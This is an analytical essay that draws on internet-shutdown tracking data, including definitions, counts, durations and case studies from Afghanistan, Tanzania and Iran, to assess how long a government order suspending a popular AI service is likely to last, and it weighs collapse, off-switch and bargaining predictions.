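# What government internet shutdowns reveal about the politics of suspending an AI service

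## What internet shutdowns are and how an AI service can be suspended

An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet access or online services that an authority orders or carries out against a population or a place. Outages caused by storms, broken cables or engineers' mistakes do not count. Governments have cut access during wars, protests, elections and school examinations, and campaigners and engineers keep records of when and where they did so, some going back to 2016. These records are relevant to the newer question of whether a government's order to stop a popular AI service would stay in force. Few writers have used shutdown data this way, so much of the comparison between shutdowns and AI suspensions relies on inference.

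### Kinds of shutdown

Two of the best-known trackers of internet shutdowns share a definition from #KeepItOn, a coalition of several hundred organisations. Access Now, the digital rights group that compiles the coalition's data, applies it to any intentional disruption that leaves communications "inaccessible or effectively unusable" for a specific population or within a location. The definition includes "unusable" because a government can ruin a connection without cutting it.

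The broadest form is a blackout, which cuts all or nearly all internet access in a country or region. Tanzania imposed one for five days around its October 2025 election. Other orders cover only one district or city, or only mobile internet. In the same month, the Indian state of Assam suspended mobile internet in Baksa district but not fixed-line access, while Odisha suspended both mobile and broadband in the city of Cuttack. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* page lists both Indian orders.

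Throttling means slowing traffic until ordinary use becomes impossible. After protests broke out in Togo in June 2025, the authorities throttled access every day from 9 a.m. to midnight between 1 July and 5 September, according to Rosson and Anthonio in *Rising repression meets global resistance*, Access Now's report on that year. They also blocked Facebook, Signal, Telegram, YouTube and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Platform blocks like these make one or a few named services unreachable while the rest of the internet works. A single episode can therefore mix several kinds of shutdown.

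Platform blocks are the type of shutdown most similar to an order against an AI service, and they are becoming more common. Rosson and Anthonio counted 58 in 27 countries in 2023, 77 in 37 countries in 2024 and 94 in 40 countries in 2025. Facebook was blocked 31 times in 2025, more than any other platform, ahead of WhatsApp with 27 blocks and TikTok with 16.

Those who order a shutdown seldom carry it out themselves. Access Now's dataset has categories for orders from national executives, state and local governments, courts, police, militaries and non-government groups, but internet service providers and mobile carriers usually do the work. When the authorities in Tripoli cut access during protests in May 2025, they did so through six major carriers. Access Now (2018) wrote that telecom companies "nearly always comply" with such orders, which can be legally binding.

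Some shutdowns do not require a company's help. Armies have bombed power stations and cables, and hackers have attacked providers. Several governments have targeted satellite internet by seizing the terminals, because they do not control the network. Rosson and Anthonio recorded 14 satellite shutdowns in 2025, up from four in 2024.

### How the trackers count

Access Now and its partners recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest total so far. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026) reports 304 shutdowns in 54 countries for 2024. Conflict was the leading trigger in 2025, with 125 cases, followed by protests and political instability with 64. Elections accounted for 12 and exams for 11. Access Now's *#KeepItOn Data Dashboard* lists 2,102 shutdowns in total since 2016.

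These totals count decisions. Access Now defines an "instance" as a disruption of more than one hour, or a series of disruptions with the same or similar circumstances, justifications, methods and perpetrators. A government that plans its cuts in advance therefore has a lower total than one that improvises. During the 2025 exam season, Iraq switched off the internet 36 times nationwide and another 16 times only in the Kurdistan region. Access Now recorded those 52 disruptions as six instances, one for each exam period. A platform block that lasts for years adds one instance in each calendar year, because Access Now treats keeping it in place as a continuing choice.

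Instances are a convenient unit for studying what happens to government orders, since each corresponds roughly to one order. But they are a poor measure of how much internet access people lost, because an afternoon's cut in one town and a national blackout of several weeks each count once.

The totals also depend on what outsiders can find out. India has had the highest count in most years, partly because its courts require the authorities to publish shutdown orders. In 2025 Myanmar had more, with 95 to India's 65, and Access Now thinks the junta has carried out hundreds of local shutdowns in recent years that nobody documented. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* reports signs of hundreds to thousands of disruptions across virtually every region of Russia in 2025, but the dataset so far includes only 17 that Russian authorities imposed at home. Counting each Russian disruption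 separately could make the world total several times larger.

China and North Korea barely appear, for a different reason. States that already filter everything have less need to shut the internet down. *Is remote measurement a better assessment of internet censorship than expert analysis* (2023), which compared censorship datasets, found that expert ratings do better than measurement in very repressive countries, where little can be verified, but that measured data are more objective.

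The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, runs a second tracker, Pulse, which records far fewer shutdowns. In early 2026 its page listed 96 shutdowns in 14 countries since January 2025. The two organisations agree on what a shutdown is but use different criteria for which cases to count. The *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* counts a blocked service only if the block is national and the service is among the ten most used in the country. Access Now has no such threshold. Pulse also excludes outages caused by malicious activity, whereas Access Now includes those caused by cyberattacks and by airstrikes on infrastructure.

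Standards of proof differ too. Internet Society (2026) acknowledged that it had asked for more specific technical data than some of its partners did, and had added some events late or left them out. In July 2026 it created an "unconfirmed" category to include more of these events, so its totals before and after that month are not strictly comparable. The rule on platform blocks probably explains much of the gap in the number of countries, because Access Now found such blocks in 40 countries.

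Neither tracker is designed to record the suspension of an AI service. Access Now counts the blocking of a platform as a shutdown when people use the platform to communicate with each other, and it classes the blocking of news sites and broadcasters as censorship. A chatbot fits neither category well because it converses, but the user is the only person in the conversation. Pulse would list a blocked chatbot only if the chatbot ranked among a country's top ten services. AI suspensions may therefore be missing from both datasets, and evidence on them has to come from individual cases.

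### Where an AI service can be cut

Someone who uses a chatbot on a phone depends on several companies. An app store supplied the app. A network operator carries each question to a data centre and brings back the answer. The model runs in that data centre on computers owned by the provider or a cloud company. A government can pressure any of these companies, and who loses access depends largely on which one it chooses.

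Governments can order network operators to block an AI service, as they do in internet shutdowns. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of women and children (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). The Philippines followed within days. Customers of Philippine internet providers could no longer open Grok's own website, but BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026) noted that Grok still worked inside the social network X. Operators block specific addresses, so people can still use a model that is available at another address.

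Removing an app from the app stores is milder, because it stops new installations but doesn't affect existing ones. In February 2025, South Korea's data protection authority announced that new downloads of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had stopped, while the web version stayed open, according to The Edge Malaysia's *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says* (2025). A few weeks earlier, Italy's regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, had found in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) that the app was gone from the Italian stores but that the website still worked, as did the accounts of people who had already registered.

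App stores may also have to decide how to respond to a regulator's notice. When the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) reported DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, both companies had to review the notice. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objected that such reviews could turn app stores into quasi-judicial arbiters of data protection disputes.

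The company that runs a model can cut off access much more thoroughly, because it can stop the model from answering. This is a provider-side suspension, and it has no close equivalent in a network shutdown. On 12 June 2026, a US export control order barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest widely available model, and the company disabled it for every customer to comply. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

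A VPN can't get around a cut like that, because the model is unavailable in every country. VPNs route a user's traffic through another place, which can hide the user's location, so they would matter if a provider cut off a single country and identified its users by location.

Provider-side suspension requires a provider that the government can reach. DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that it had never entered the Italian market and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data anyway, but Italy has little power over computers in China. If the company ignores the order, the government can still act against the network operators and app stores that do business in Italy.

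Cloud companies and other resellers may also provide access to an AI model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), had launched Fable 5 through both a platform that Anthropic operated and Amazon Bedrock, which runs within AWS's own infrastructure. AWS had to close the Bedrock route itself. It told customers in a status notice, copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". GitHub (2026) withdrew the model from its coding assistant, Copilot, on the same day, citing Anthropic's announcement. Both companies kept Anthropic's other models available. Because both resellers followed Anthropic, an order to that one company was enough to close their routes as well.

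These measures do not affect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training, are stored in files, and anyone with those files and a suitable computer can run the model without an app store, the developer's servers or an internet connection. A government could slow new copying by ordering websites to stop hosting the files, but it would have to find existing copies machine by machine. DeepSeek has released the weights of its main models, so the 2025 measures against its app and website did not affect copies already on other people's computers.

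In practice the exemption is narrower than it sounds, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and most people use them through a company that hosts them. A government can order that company to stop, as it can any other provider. But dozens of hosts in many countries may serve the same model, which would make it difficult to suspend.

### What "pause" can mean

In debates about AI, "pause" can mean several different things. One is a suspension order, in which a government orders a service to stop operating, for everyone or for a class of users, until the government lifts the order. Another is a halt to training new models, such as the pause of at least six months that the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to adopt in an open letter in March 2023. Companies also delay their own products, as OpenAI did when it held back the full version of its language model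 GPT-2 for most of 2019 because it feared misuse.

Shutdown records are useful for understanding suspension orders, but reveal very little about training halts or voluntary product delays. A suspension, like a block on WhatsApp, takes away something that people already use and may have built their work around. A training halt leaves every existing service running, so the public loses nothing it already uses, and enforcing the halt means monitoring data centres. When a company voluntarily delays a product, there is no order to defy or overturn.

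### What it means for an order to hold

The durability of an order includes how long it stays in force, how fully people obey it during that time, and whether it ends on the government's terms.

A shutdown's recorded time in force depends on the tracker. Access Now counts in days, so it records a two-hour cut as one day. Pulse marks a shutdown as ended when traffic has recovered to at least 80 per cent of its earlier level, whatever the government has announced. At the start of 2026, 75 shutdowns in 33 countries were still running from the year before, so the data give only a minimum length for them.

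Companies that receive a shutdown order may comply, stall or refuse. Users may then give up the blocked service or find a way to keep using it, which is called evasion. Access Now's remark that telecom companies nearly always comply does not cover users. Its methodology lists people's regular use of VPNs among the reasons platform blocks are hard to count.

An order ends on the government's terms if its stated purpose has been met or has lapsed, as when exams finish. It is reversed if the public, a court, business or another government forces the authorities to lift it early. Nepal banned 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025 for failing to register, and withdrew the ban four days later amid deadly protests.

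How long an order lasts and how well it is obeyed can vary independently. A platform block may officially stay in place for years while much of the population uses a VPN every day. The Fable 5 order was short-lived but well obeyed. Anthropic and its resellers complied within hours, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* describes a developer trying the restored service that same summer.

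## Three predictions about an order to suspend a popular AI service

Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order within hours, and the US Commerce Department lifted it less than three weeks later. Some commentators took the quick ending as evidence that a government cannot keep a useful AI model away from people for long. Others were more struck by how fast the model had disappeared, or by the private deal that brought it back.

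These reactions suggest three predictions about the next such order. The collapse prediction is that the government soon gives up, because users and firms depend on the service and politicians will not tolerate losing it. The off-switch prediction is that a determined government can keep the service off for as long as it likes. The bargaining prediction is that the government uses the order to extract conditions from the provider and lifts it when the provider accepts them, while the public mostly watches. These predictions take some inference, because most of the writers whose claims they rest on were arguing about whether the June order was wise or whether AI development should stop, and few were forecasting how long a future order would last.

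### The order collapses

The argument for an early collapse is:

1. People and businesses have built AI services into work that they cannot easily stop.
2. Cutting off a popular service causes losses straight away, and some of the losers, such as large firms and allied governments, have influence over the politicians responsible.
3. Comparable models remain available, so the order removes little of the danger that justified it.
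4. Politicians will not go on defending a measure with obvious costs and doubtful benefits.
5. The government therefore lifts the order early, before it has achieved its purpose.

Opponents of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, make the argument from dependence most directly. According to Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, the bill would let homeland security officials have a model shut down if it endangered lives or the economy. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* objects that AI agents are entering banking, power grids and water systems, so the bill would put kill switches into infrastructure that the whole US economy relies on. Lawyers and technologists make a similar objection in an article that the University of Florida (2026) carried.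 Both pieces warn that building a switch is dangerous, but neither predicts that officials who used one would soon relent, although that is a natural inference if the damage would be as great as they say.

*Affective Preconditions for AI Safety* (Kim, 2026) treats dependence as psychological and asks whether people can keep a system offline once they have stopped it, an ability Kim calls "reactivation resistance". In a study that followed 234 university students in Singapore, habitual use of AI predicted growing attachment to it. Kim also surveyed 301 American adults and concluded that use comes before emotional closeness, but a one-time survey is weak evidence about which came first. Neither study, as Kim describes it, tested what people do when the service disappears. Kim's political example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, when a corporate refusal, a presidential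 ban and a military transition order came within nine days. The military system changed providers and kept operating, so the dispute is better evidence that customers can replace a supplier than that they cannot give one up.

People with influence did complain about the June order. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, describes an open letter in which security leaders said the government had taken the best models away from defenders. The think tank CEPA said the order had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes a slower harm from excessive export controls, which cut off sales that high-tech companies need to pay for their next products.

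Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, comes closest to stating the whole prediction. Cody argues that the lifting of the order showed how hard it was to sustain "while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere". The order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, even though that model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Cody sees a pattern of failed American controls on software. In the 1990s, officials classed strong encryption as a munition, but by 1996 they had moved most commercial encryption to Commerce Department controls because they saw that they could not contain published mathematics. Commerce later withdrew a proposed rule on intrusion software after security researchers and industry objected. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) also argue that export controls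 cannot stop the most capable AI models from spreading.

These precedents are a poor match for a suspended service. Encryption controls took years to loosen, and they failed partly because the mathematics was already public. Ordinary users of a hosted model never receive the trained model itself, which Cody calls "a file, transmittable in seconds". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the weights stay on the servers. Fable 5's customers therefore had no weights to copy when it went offline.

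The premises about dependence and substitutes are also in tension. If GPT-5.5 can do the same work as Fable 5, suspending Fable 5 achieves little but also does little harm. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) argues that the short-term economic harm to Europe would be modest because GPT-5.5 and open-weight models were available. The collapse argument is strongest when a small, well-connected group needs one particular model, as the cyber defenders said they did in June. An order covering every comparable model would cause much more disruption, but critics could no longer dismiss it by pointing to substitutes.

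### Leicht's argument and the replies to it

Anton Leicht, who studies the political economy of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, gives a much fuller account of why politicians would be reluctant to stop AI in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), though he writes about a halt to AI development rather than a suspension order. He was responding to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop the construction of data centres.

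He starts with the bill's supporters, who come from the populist edges of both parties. He thinks ideas that start there rarely become law. Moderates can block the bill, and condemning a pause is an easy way for them to show that their own proposals are not hostile to growth. Within hours of the bill's introduction, moderate Democrats had called it "idiocy" and "China First".

Leicht expects that if a broader anti-AI coalition did pass a pause, it would be a bad one. Groups worried about jobs or the environment have bigger lobbies than people worried about catastrophe, so they would win most disputes over the details. Sponsors would want a victory before the presidential primaries and would put off the hardest part, an enforceable international treaty. Computing power, capital and talent would then move abroad, where American voters have no say. A single country that refused to join could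 defeat the plan.

Some of this applies to a suspension order. Politicians may distance themselves from a costly restriction on a chatbot just as they may from one on data centres, and users can switch to a substitute far faster than a company can move a data centre. But the difficulty of finding sixty votes in the Senate, which Leicht stresses, doesn't carry over, because the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with a letter. Leicht also concedes that a pause is "something a government could enact", because AI development depends on a supply chain that ends in huge data centres. He doubts that politicians would pass a good pause, but he doesn't predict that they would abandon one already in force.

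Supporters of a pause think he has misjudged the politics. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a point-by-point reply, argues that he assumes a stable political climate even though AI is becoming important to voters faster than any other issue. On this view, the pause movement aims to make the public and policymakers so concerned about the risk that today's party divisions no longer decide the matter. According to the reply, the US national security establishment would probably resist a pause that bound only America, and the president would probably veto it or negotiate an international one.

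Leicht answered in the comments that this would require a movement strong enough to get a pause past every political obstacle but too weak to stop security officials from delaying it while they negotiated with other countries. Pause supporters replied that such a large demand will probably succeed only if people broadly understand that AI is going to replace humanity, and that people who understood this would want a pause that worked.

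A contributor to another online discussion, *AI Pause*, cites the COVID-19 pandemic to argue that people remember how to adapt their lives to restrictions and can do so fast. Pandemic restrictions did last for months in many countries, but people could see the illness the rules were meant to limit, whereas the danger from an AI model may be a flaw that only a few specialists have examined.

If the pause supporters are right about opinion, a suspension could last longer than the collapse prediction implies, because some of the public would side with the government. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which half of US adults said AI development should be paused. But a person can support a pause in development without giving up anything they use today, and the same person might not accept losing a chatbot they rely on at work.

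The collapse prediction is that a suspension would last days or a few weeks. Many users would find a way around it or move to a substitute, making the order look futile, and the government would reverse it with the original problem unsolved. The writers do not give a number of days, so the short duration is an inference from how quickly they expect the losses to begin.

### The government keeps the service off

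The off-switch argument starts from the technology:

1. The most capable models run on computers that their developers or a few cloud companies control.
2. Those companies have staff and property within the government's reach, so they obey its orders.
3. Once they switch a model off, users have no technical means of bringing it back.
4. Governments have kept internet shutdowns in place despite protests and economic losses.
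5. A government that accepts the cost can therefore keep an AI service off for as long as it likes.

Many people saw the June order as proof of the first three premises. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* drew the lesson that a government could switch off access to a leading AI system "with a single directive". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) said that the kill switch was "no longer a hypothesis" for Europe. The Oman Observer column *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict* (2026) warned that if other countries' economies come to run on models made and regulated in America, "the US government will control the on-off switch".

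Europe could gain some leverage by hosting more of the data centres, as Shamir recommends. But this might not be enough, as a reader points out in a comment under Shamir's article, because Washington's power rests on the company's obedience to American officials, and moving the computers abroad would not change that.

All of this concerns the ability to turn a model off. The evidence about keeping it off comes from internet shutdowns, some of which, like Togo's in 2025, have lasted for months. The June order ended too soon to show whether an American government would keep an AI model off for that long.

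Even Rozenshtein, who described frontier models as assets that Washington might "switch on and off", expected a quick settlement because he thought a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry. He therefore supports the premises about control but not the conclusion about how long a ban would last.

Christakis raises another objection in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order should not be read as a deliberate kill switch against Europe, since it may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern or a disproportionate response to one. Washington would have the same power over European users whatever its motive, but the motive affects how long an order is likely to last. A government worried about a security flaw has a reason to lift the order once the company fixes the flaw, while a government that wants to weaken a rival or punish a company does not.

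The power to suspend an AI service may soon have a firmer basis in law. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). By late November, Lieu was the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers before its session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *AISN #75*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, also predicts that governments will intervene more often as AI systems become more powerful. A standing legal power would make a suspension easier to start and harder to challenge in court, but it would not reduce the cost of a long one.

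Under this prediction, the government decides how long the suspension lasts and on what terms it ends. Almost no users evade a suspension carried out by the provider, although they may find substitutes. The argument is strongest when the US government acts against an American company, and much weaker when a government has no power over the provider.

### The order ends in a deal

The bargaining argument puts the decision in the hands of a few officials and executives:

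1. The government objects to something specific about the service, and the provider can change it.
2. The provider loses money and customers every day, so it has a strong reason to offer changes.
3. A long suspension also hurts the government, which wants a successful AI industry and good relations with its allies.
4. The two sides negotiate in private, while most users wait or turn to other services.
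5. The order therefore ends when the provider accepts conditions that the government can call a success.

On 19 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, Shamir predicted that the government and Anthropic would probably reach some agreement. He reasoned that the order also covered foreign nationals working inside American AI labs, so keeping it in force would be like telling Anthropic to stop developing new models. His forecast deserves more weight than explanations people gave after the order ended, but it is only one case.

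The terms became clearer afterwards. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5, a version of the model with fewer safeguards, remained available only to approved US organisations. The two sides had negotiated these terms privately, and the article warns that an emergency order with no expiry date can become "an open-ended bargaining chip".

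Cody also knew about the additional safeguards and still described the outcome as a reversal. We can't resolve this disagreement from the length of the order, because a collapse and a successful negotiation can both take three weeks. What each side had been willing to accept beforehand matters more. The order worked as a bargaining tool if Anthropic had refused the safeguards and then agreed to them, but the government gained little by holding out if the company had offered the same safeguards on the first day.

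The assumption that the government wants something specific may also be wrong. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, and a senior Pentagon official had publicly called its chief executive a liar. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks an observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor, although his argument does not depend on it. If officials mainly want to punish a company, better safeguards may not satisfy them. A provider can also refuse to negotiate, as DeepSeek in effect did with Italy's regulator.

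The idea that the public mostly watches is inferred from the fact that the talks were private. The June order drew open letters and loud protests from European politicians, one of whom compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. But people can be angry about an order without influencing the terms for lifting it, and none of these accounts attributes a condition in the final deal to public pressure.

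A bargained suspension lasts as long as the talks do, which could be days or many months. Evasion has little effect on its length unless so many people evade the order that the provider stops losing customers and has less reason to settle. The suspension ends with conditions on the provider, some of which may outlast it.

### Where the predictions differ

The three predictions disagree on four points that evidence can help to settle.

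| | Collapse | Off-switch | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reaction | Angry users push politicians to act | Anger may be strong, but the government outlasts it | Most people wait or switch services |
| Cost | Losses to users and firms become too much for the government | The government accepts the losses | Losses to the provider make it offer concessions |
| Evasion | Widespread, so the order looks futile | Too limited to matter | Has little effect on the talks |
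| Who can lift the order | Courts, legislators, firms or allies can force the government to lift it | Only the government that issued it | The government, once the provider agrees to its conditions |

The total harm from a suspension matters less than who bears it and for how long. Shamir expected the harm to Europe to compound only if the restriction continued and American models became much better than the alternatives. A suspension of a few weeks may therefore be a poor guide to the harm from one that lasts a year.

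Someone who switches from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5 is substituting, which the order allows. Someone who reaches a blocked chatbot through a VPN is evading the order. Both can keep working, which weakens the economic pressure to lift the order. But if the government's aim is to stop people using one dangerous model, only evasion defeats that aim.

Who can lift an order depends heavily on national law. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June directive on 23 June, arguing that it exceeded the government's statutory authority, and public access to Fable 5 returned about a week later. Rasser considers the legal basis unsettled, because a foreign user who sends a question to a model on American servers never receives the software. Rozenshtein found the framework plausible on its face but was unsure whether remote use counts as an export. The Atlantic Council article proposes that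 emergency orders should expire after thirty days unless the government renews them, each time with new evidence.

### What would count against each prediction

The collapse prediction would look doubtful if a government kept a widely used service offline for many months despite heavy losses and organised opposition. A shorter suspension could also count against it if the government lifted the order only after the provider accepted burdensome conditions it had earlier refused. If users barely noticed the loss because they had cheap substitutes, a long suspension would show only that this service was easy to replace. The argument from dependence could still be right about services that are harder to replace.

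The strongest evidence against the off-switch prediction would be a government that publicly committed itself to a suspension and then gave in to a court, business or an ally with its demands unmet. Widespread use of the suspended model through leaked weights or an uncooperative reseller would also count against it. The prediction risks being circular, because anyone can say afterwards that a government that gave in was never determined. To test it fairly, researchers would have to judge determination beforehand, from what officials said they wanted and what losses they had already accepted.

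The bargaining prediction fails if the government lifts an order without obtaining anything, or keeps it after the provider has met every stated condition. It would also fail if public protest, rather than the provider's concessions, determined when the order ended. Almost any settlement will include some promise that both sides can call a concession, so testing the prediction means comparing the terms with what the provider was already doing or had offered before the order.

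## How long shutdowns last and what ends them

Most internet shutdowns end within a day, but a few last for years. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) reports that 70.8 per cent of the shutdowns its Pulse tracker recorded in those years lasted a day or less, and 95.4 per cent ended within 30 days. Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* puts the total at 916 shutdowns in 61 countries, so about 42 lasted more than 30 days.

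The US order against Claude Fable 5 lasted almost three weeks, longer than at least seven in ten of the shutdowns in the Pulse data. Commentators nevertheless treated it as a quick collapse.

### Length by type and trigger

The pattern varies with the type of shutdown. Internet Society's figures, which run to the end of 2025, are:

| Type | Short cases | Long cases |
|---|---|---|
| National shutdown | 83.1% lasted a day or less | The longest lasted 102 days |
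| Regional shutdown | 89.8% lasted less than a week | 5.3% lasted 30 days or more, and the longest over two years |
| Blocking of services or content | Many were short | Blocks still in force have a median age of over 900 days |

Regional shutdowns make up more than half of the events. The Internet Society suggests that they last longer on average than national ones because they do less economic and reputational damage. Blocking particular services leaves the rest of the internet running, which probably makes a block even less damaging to keep in place. In China, local search engines and social networks also do much of what the blocked foreign ones did. Myanmar's junta has blocked Facebook and other social media since the day after its coup in February 2021, and Russia had blocked or restricted several Western platforms for 1,404 days by the end of 2025.

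In individual cases, the length of a shutdown varies fairly consistently with its trigger, though neither Internet Society nor Access Now publishes a full distribution of lengths by trigger. Exam shutdowns are the shortest, with Iraq's lasting about two hours a day during the exam season. Election shutdowns tend to last for days. Internet Society's *Are Congo and Uganda Election-related Internet Shutdowns a Sign of Things* (2026) describes a two-day cut in the Republic of Congo that began on the morning of the vote on 15 March 2026.

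Protest shutdowns vary more in length. Rosson and Anthonio record one that lasted at least three hours in Angola in July 2025 and another that lasted nearly two weeks in the Panamanian province of Bocas del Toro. Nearly all the longest regional shutdowns come from armed conflict or severe instability. In Al Hudaydah, Yemen, Houthi forces sabotaged fibre-optic cables in September 2020, and the outage continued for 523 days, long after the fighting that led to it.

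The share of very short shutdowns depends partly on how the trackers count. Pulse lists 59 exam shutdowns for 2025, while Access Now, which counts by exam period, lists 11. If Pulse also counted by exam period, hundreds of two-hour events would become a much smaller number of longer ones. The 70.8 per cent figure therefore describes individual cuts reasonably well, but it overstates how quickly governments abandon a policy of cutting access.

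### Why unfinished cases matter

Many shutdowns have no end date to record, including the 75 that Access Now found still running at the start of 2026. Rosson and Anthonio (2026) warn in *Deliberately forgotten* that shutdowns with no end in sight are becoming more common every year.

Leaving these cases out makes shutdowns look much shorter than they are. Suppose that governments issue ten orders on the same day and a researcher checks on them 1,000 days later. Six ended after one day, two ended after ten days, and two are still in force. The average for the eight finished orders is:

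(6 × 1 + 2 × 10) / 8 = 3.25 days

If the researcher includes the unfinished orders at the age they have reached so far, the average becomes:

(6 × 1 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 1,000) / 10 = 202.6 days

Even this is a minimum, because the two orders may continue for years.

Looking only at orders still in force causes the opposite error. In this example, their median age is 1,000 days, although most of all the orders issued lasted one day. The Internet Society's 900-day median for active blocks has the same bias, because a long block is much more likely than a short one to be in force on the day of the count. The median is therefore not a reliable estimate of how long a new block will last.

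A better method is to calculate what share of orders remains in force after each length of time. In the example, 40 per cent outlast the first day and 20 per cent outlast the tenth. This method, which statisticians call the Kaplan–Meier estimate, can also use recent orders. Suppose an eleventh order is five days old and still in force. It raises the share that outlasts the first day to 5 out of 11. It has not reached day ten, so for that day the researcher uses only the four older orders that did, two of which lasted longer. Multiplying 5/11 by 2/4 gives an estimate that 23 per cent of orders last more than ten days.

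In the Pulse totals, about 29 per cent of shutdowns lasted more than a day and 4.6 per cent lasted more than 30 days, so roughly one in six of those that lasted more than a day went on for more than a month.

The start date of a shutdown can also be missing. China's blocking of foreign platforms is the longest case in the data, at 2,556 days, but it began before 1 January 2019, when Pulse started counting it. The figure therefore mostly reflects how long Pulse has kept records.

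### Afghanistan, September and October 2025

The Taliban started with individual provinces, cutting fibre-optic internet in Balkh, in the north, on 16 September 2025. A provincial spokesman said the supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, had ordered this to prevent immorality. Other provinces lost their fibre connections over the following days, but mobile internet still worked.

On 29 September the Taliban cut fixed and mobile internet across Afghanistan, and most phone service also failed. Rosson and Anthonio estimate that the year's Afghan shutdowns affected more than 43 million people. The internet had been one of the last links to the outside world for women and girls, whom the Taliban had barred from most education and work.

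Service returned on 1 October, after about 48 hours. Taliban officials denied that they had banned the internet and blamed worn-out cables. The BBC later reported that ministers in Kabul had persuaded the prime minister to restore access against Akhundzada's wishes. If that account is right, opposition inside the government ended the blackout. The Taliban's ministries, banks and airports all needed the network, so the officials running the country had good reason to object.

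### Tanzania, October and November 2025

Tanzania voted on 29 October 2025 while the main opposition leader was in jail. Protests broke out that day and the authorities cut internet access nationwide. The blackout coincided with a curfew, a power cut and a crackdown in which security forces shot protesters. According to Rosson and Anthonio, the authorities later extended the order to satellite internet.

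Tanzania's electoral commission declared President Samia Suluhu Hassan the winner on 1 November. She took the oath of office on 3 November, and internet access began to return the same day, although some social media remained restricted. The government did not explain why it restored access, but the timing suggests it no longer thought it needed the blackout, because the protests had subsided and the president had begun her new term.

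The blackout was less effective at hiding the violence. Activists got some recordings out of the country while it was in force, and many more appeared after it ended.

### Iran, January to May 2026

Iran had two national blackouts in the first half of 2026. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, dates the first to about 8 p.m. on 8 January, during mass protests. Traffic stayed close to zero for almost three weeks, apart from brief returns on 21 and 25 January, and began to recover more fully on 27 January. It reached only about half its earlier level, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout*.

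The second blackout began on 28 February, the day the United States and Israel launched air strikes on Iran. Traffic fell to well under 1 per cent of its previous level. NIAC (2026), an Iranian American advocacy organisation, considers the security argument for this blackout more straightforward than for the January one, since the country was under attack. But the blackout continued for 48 days after the warring sides announced a ceasefire on 8 April.

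Some people in Iran had internet access throughout. *The price of access* (Payande, 2026) describes how access came to depend on status and money. Favoured users could bypass the national filters with "white SIM cards" issued by the authorities. Approved customers could buy a service called Internet Pro, though DW reported that many still needed a VPN to open Instagram, X or YouTube. *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), by IODA, a group that measures internet outages, treats this tiered access as a change in how Iran controls information. Tiered access also made a long blackout easier to sustain, because the state could reconnect the businesses and officials it needed most while leaving everyone else offline.

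The shutdown ended through a dispute within the state, which Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) describes. On 12 May President Masoud Pezeshkian set up a committee on internet policy under his first vice-president. Eleven of its 15 members met on 25 May and voted nine to two to restore access. Traffic started to rise the next day. Within hours, an administrative court suspended the committee in response to a complaint from four people, including a member of the council that normally sets internet policy. The government kept restoring access anyway, and its officials argued that the committee had the authority of the Supreme National Security Council.

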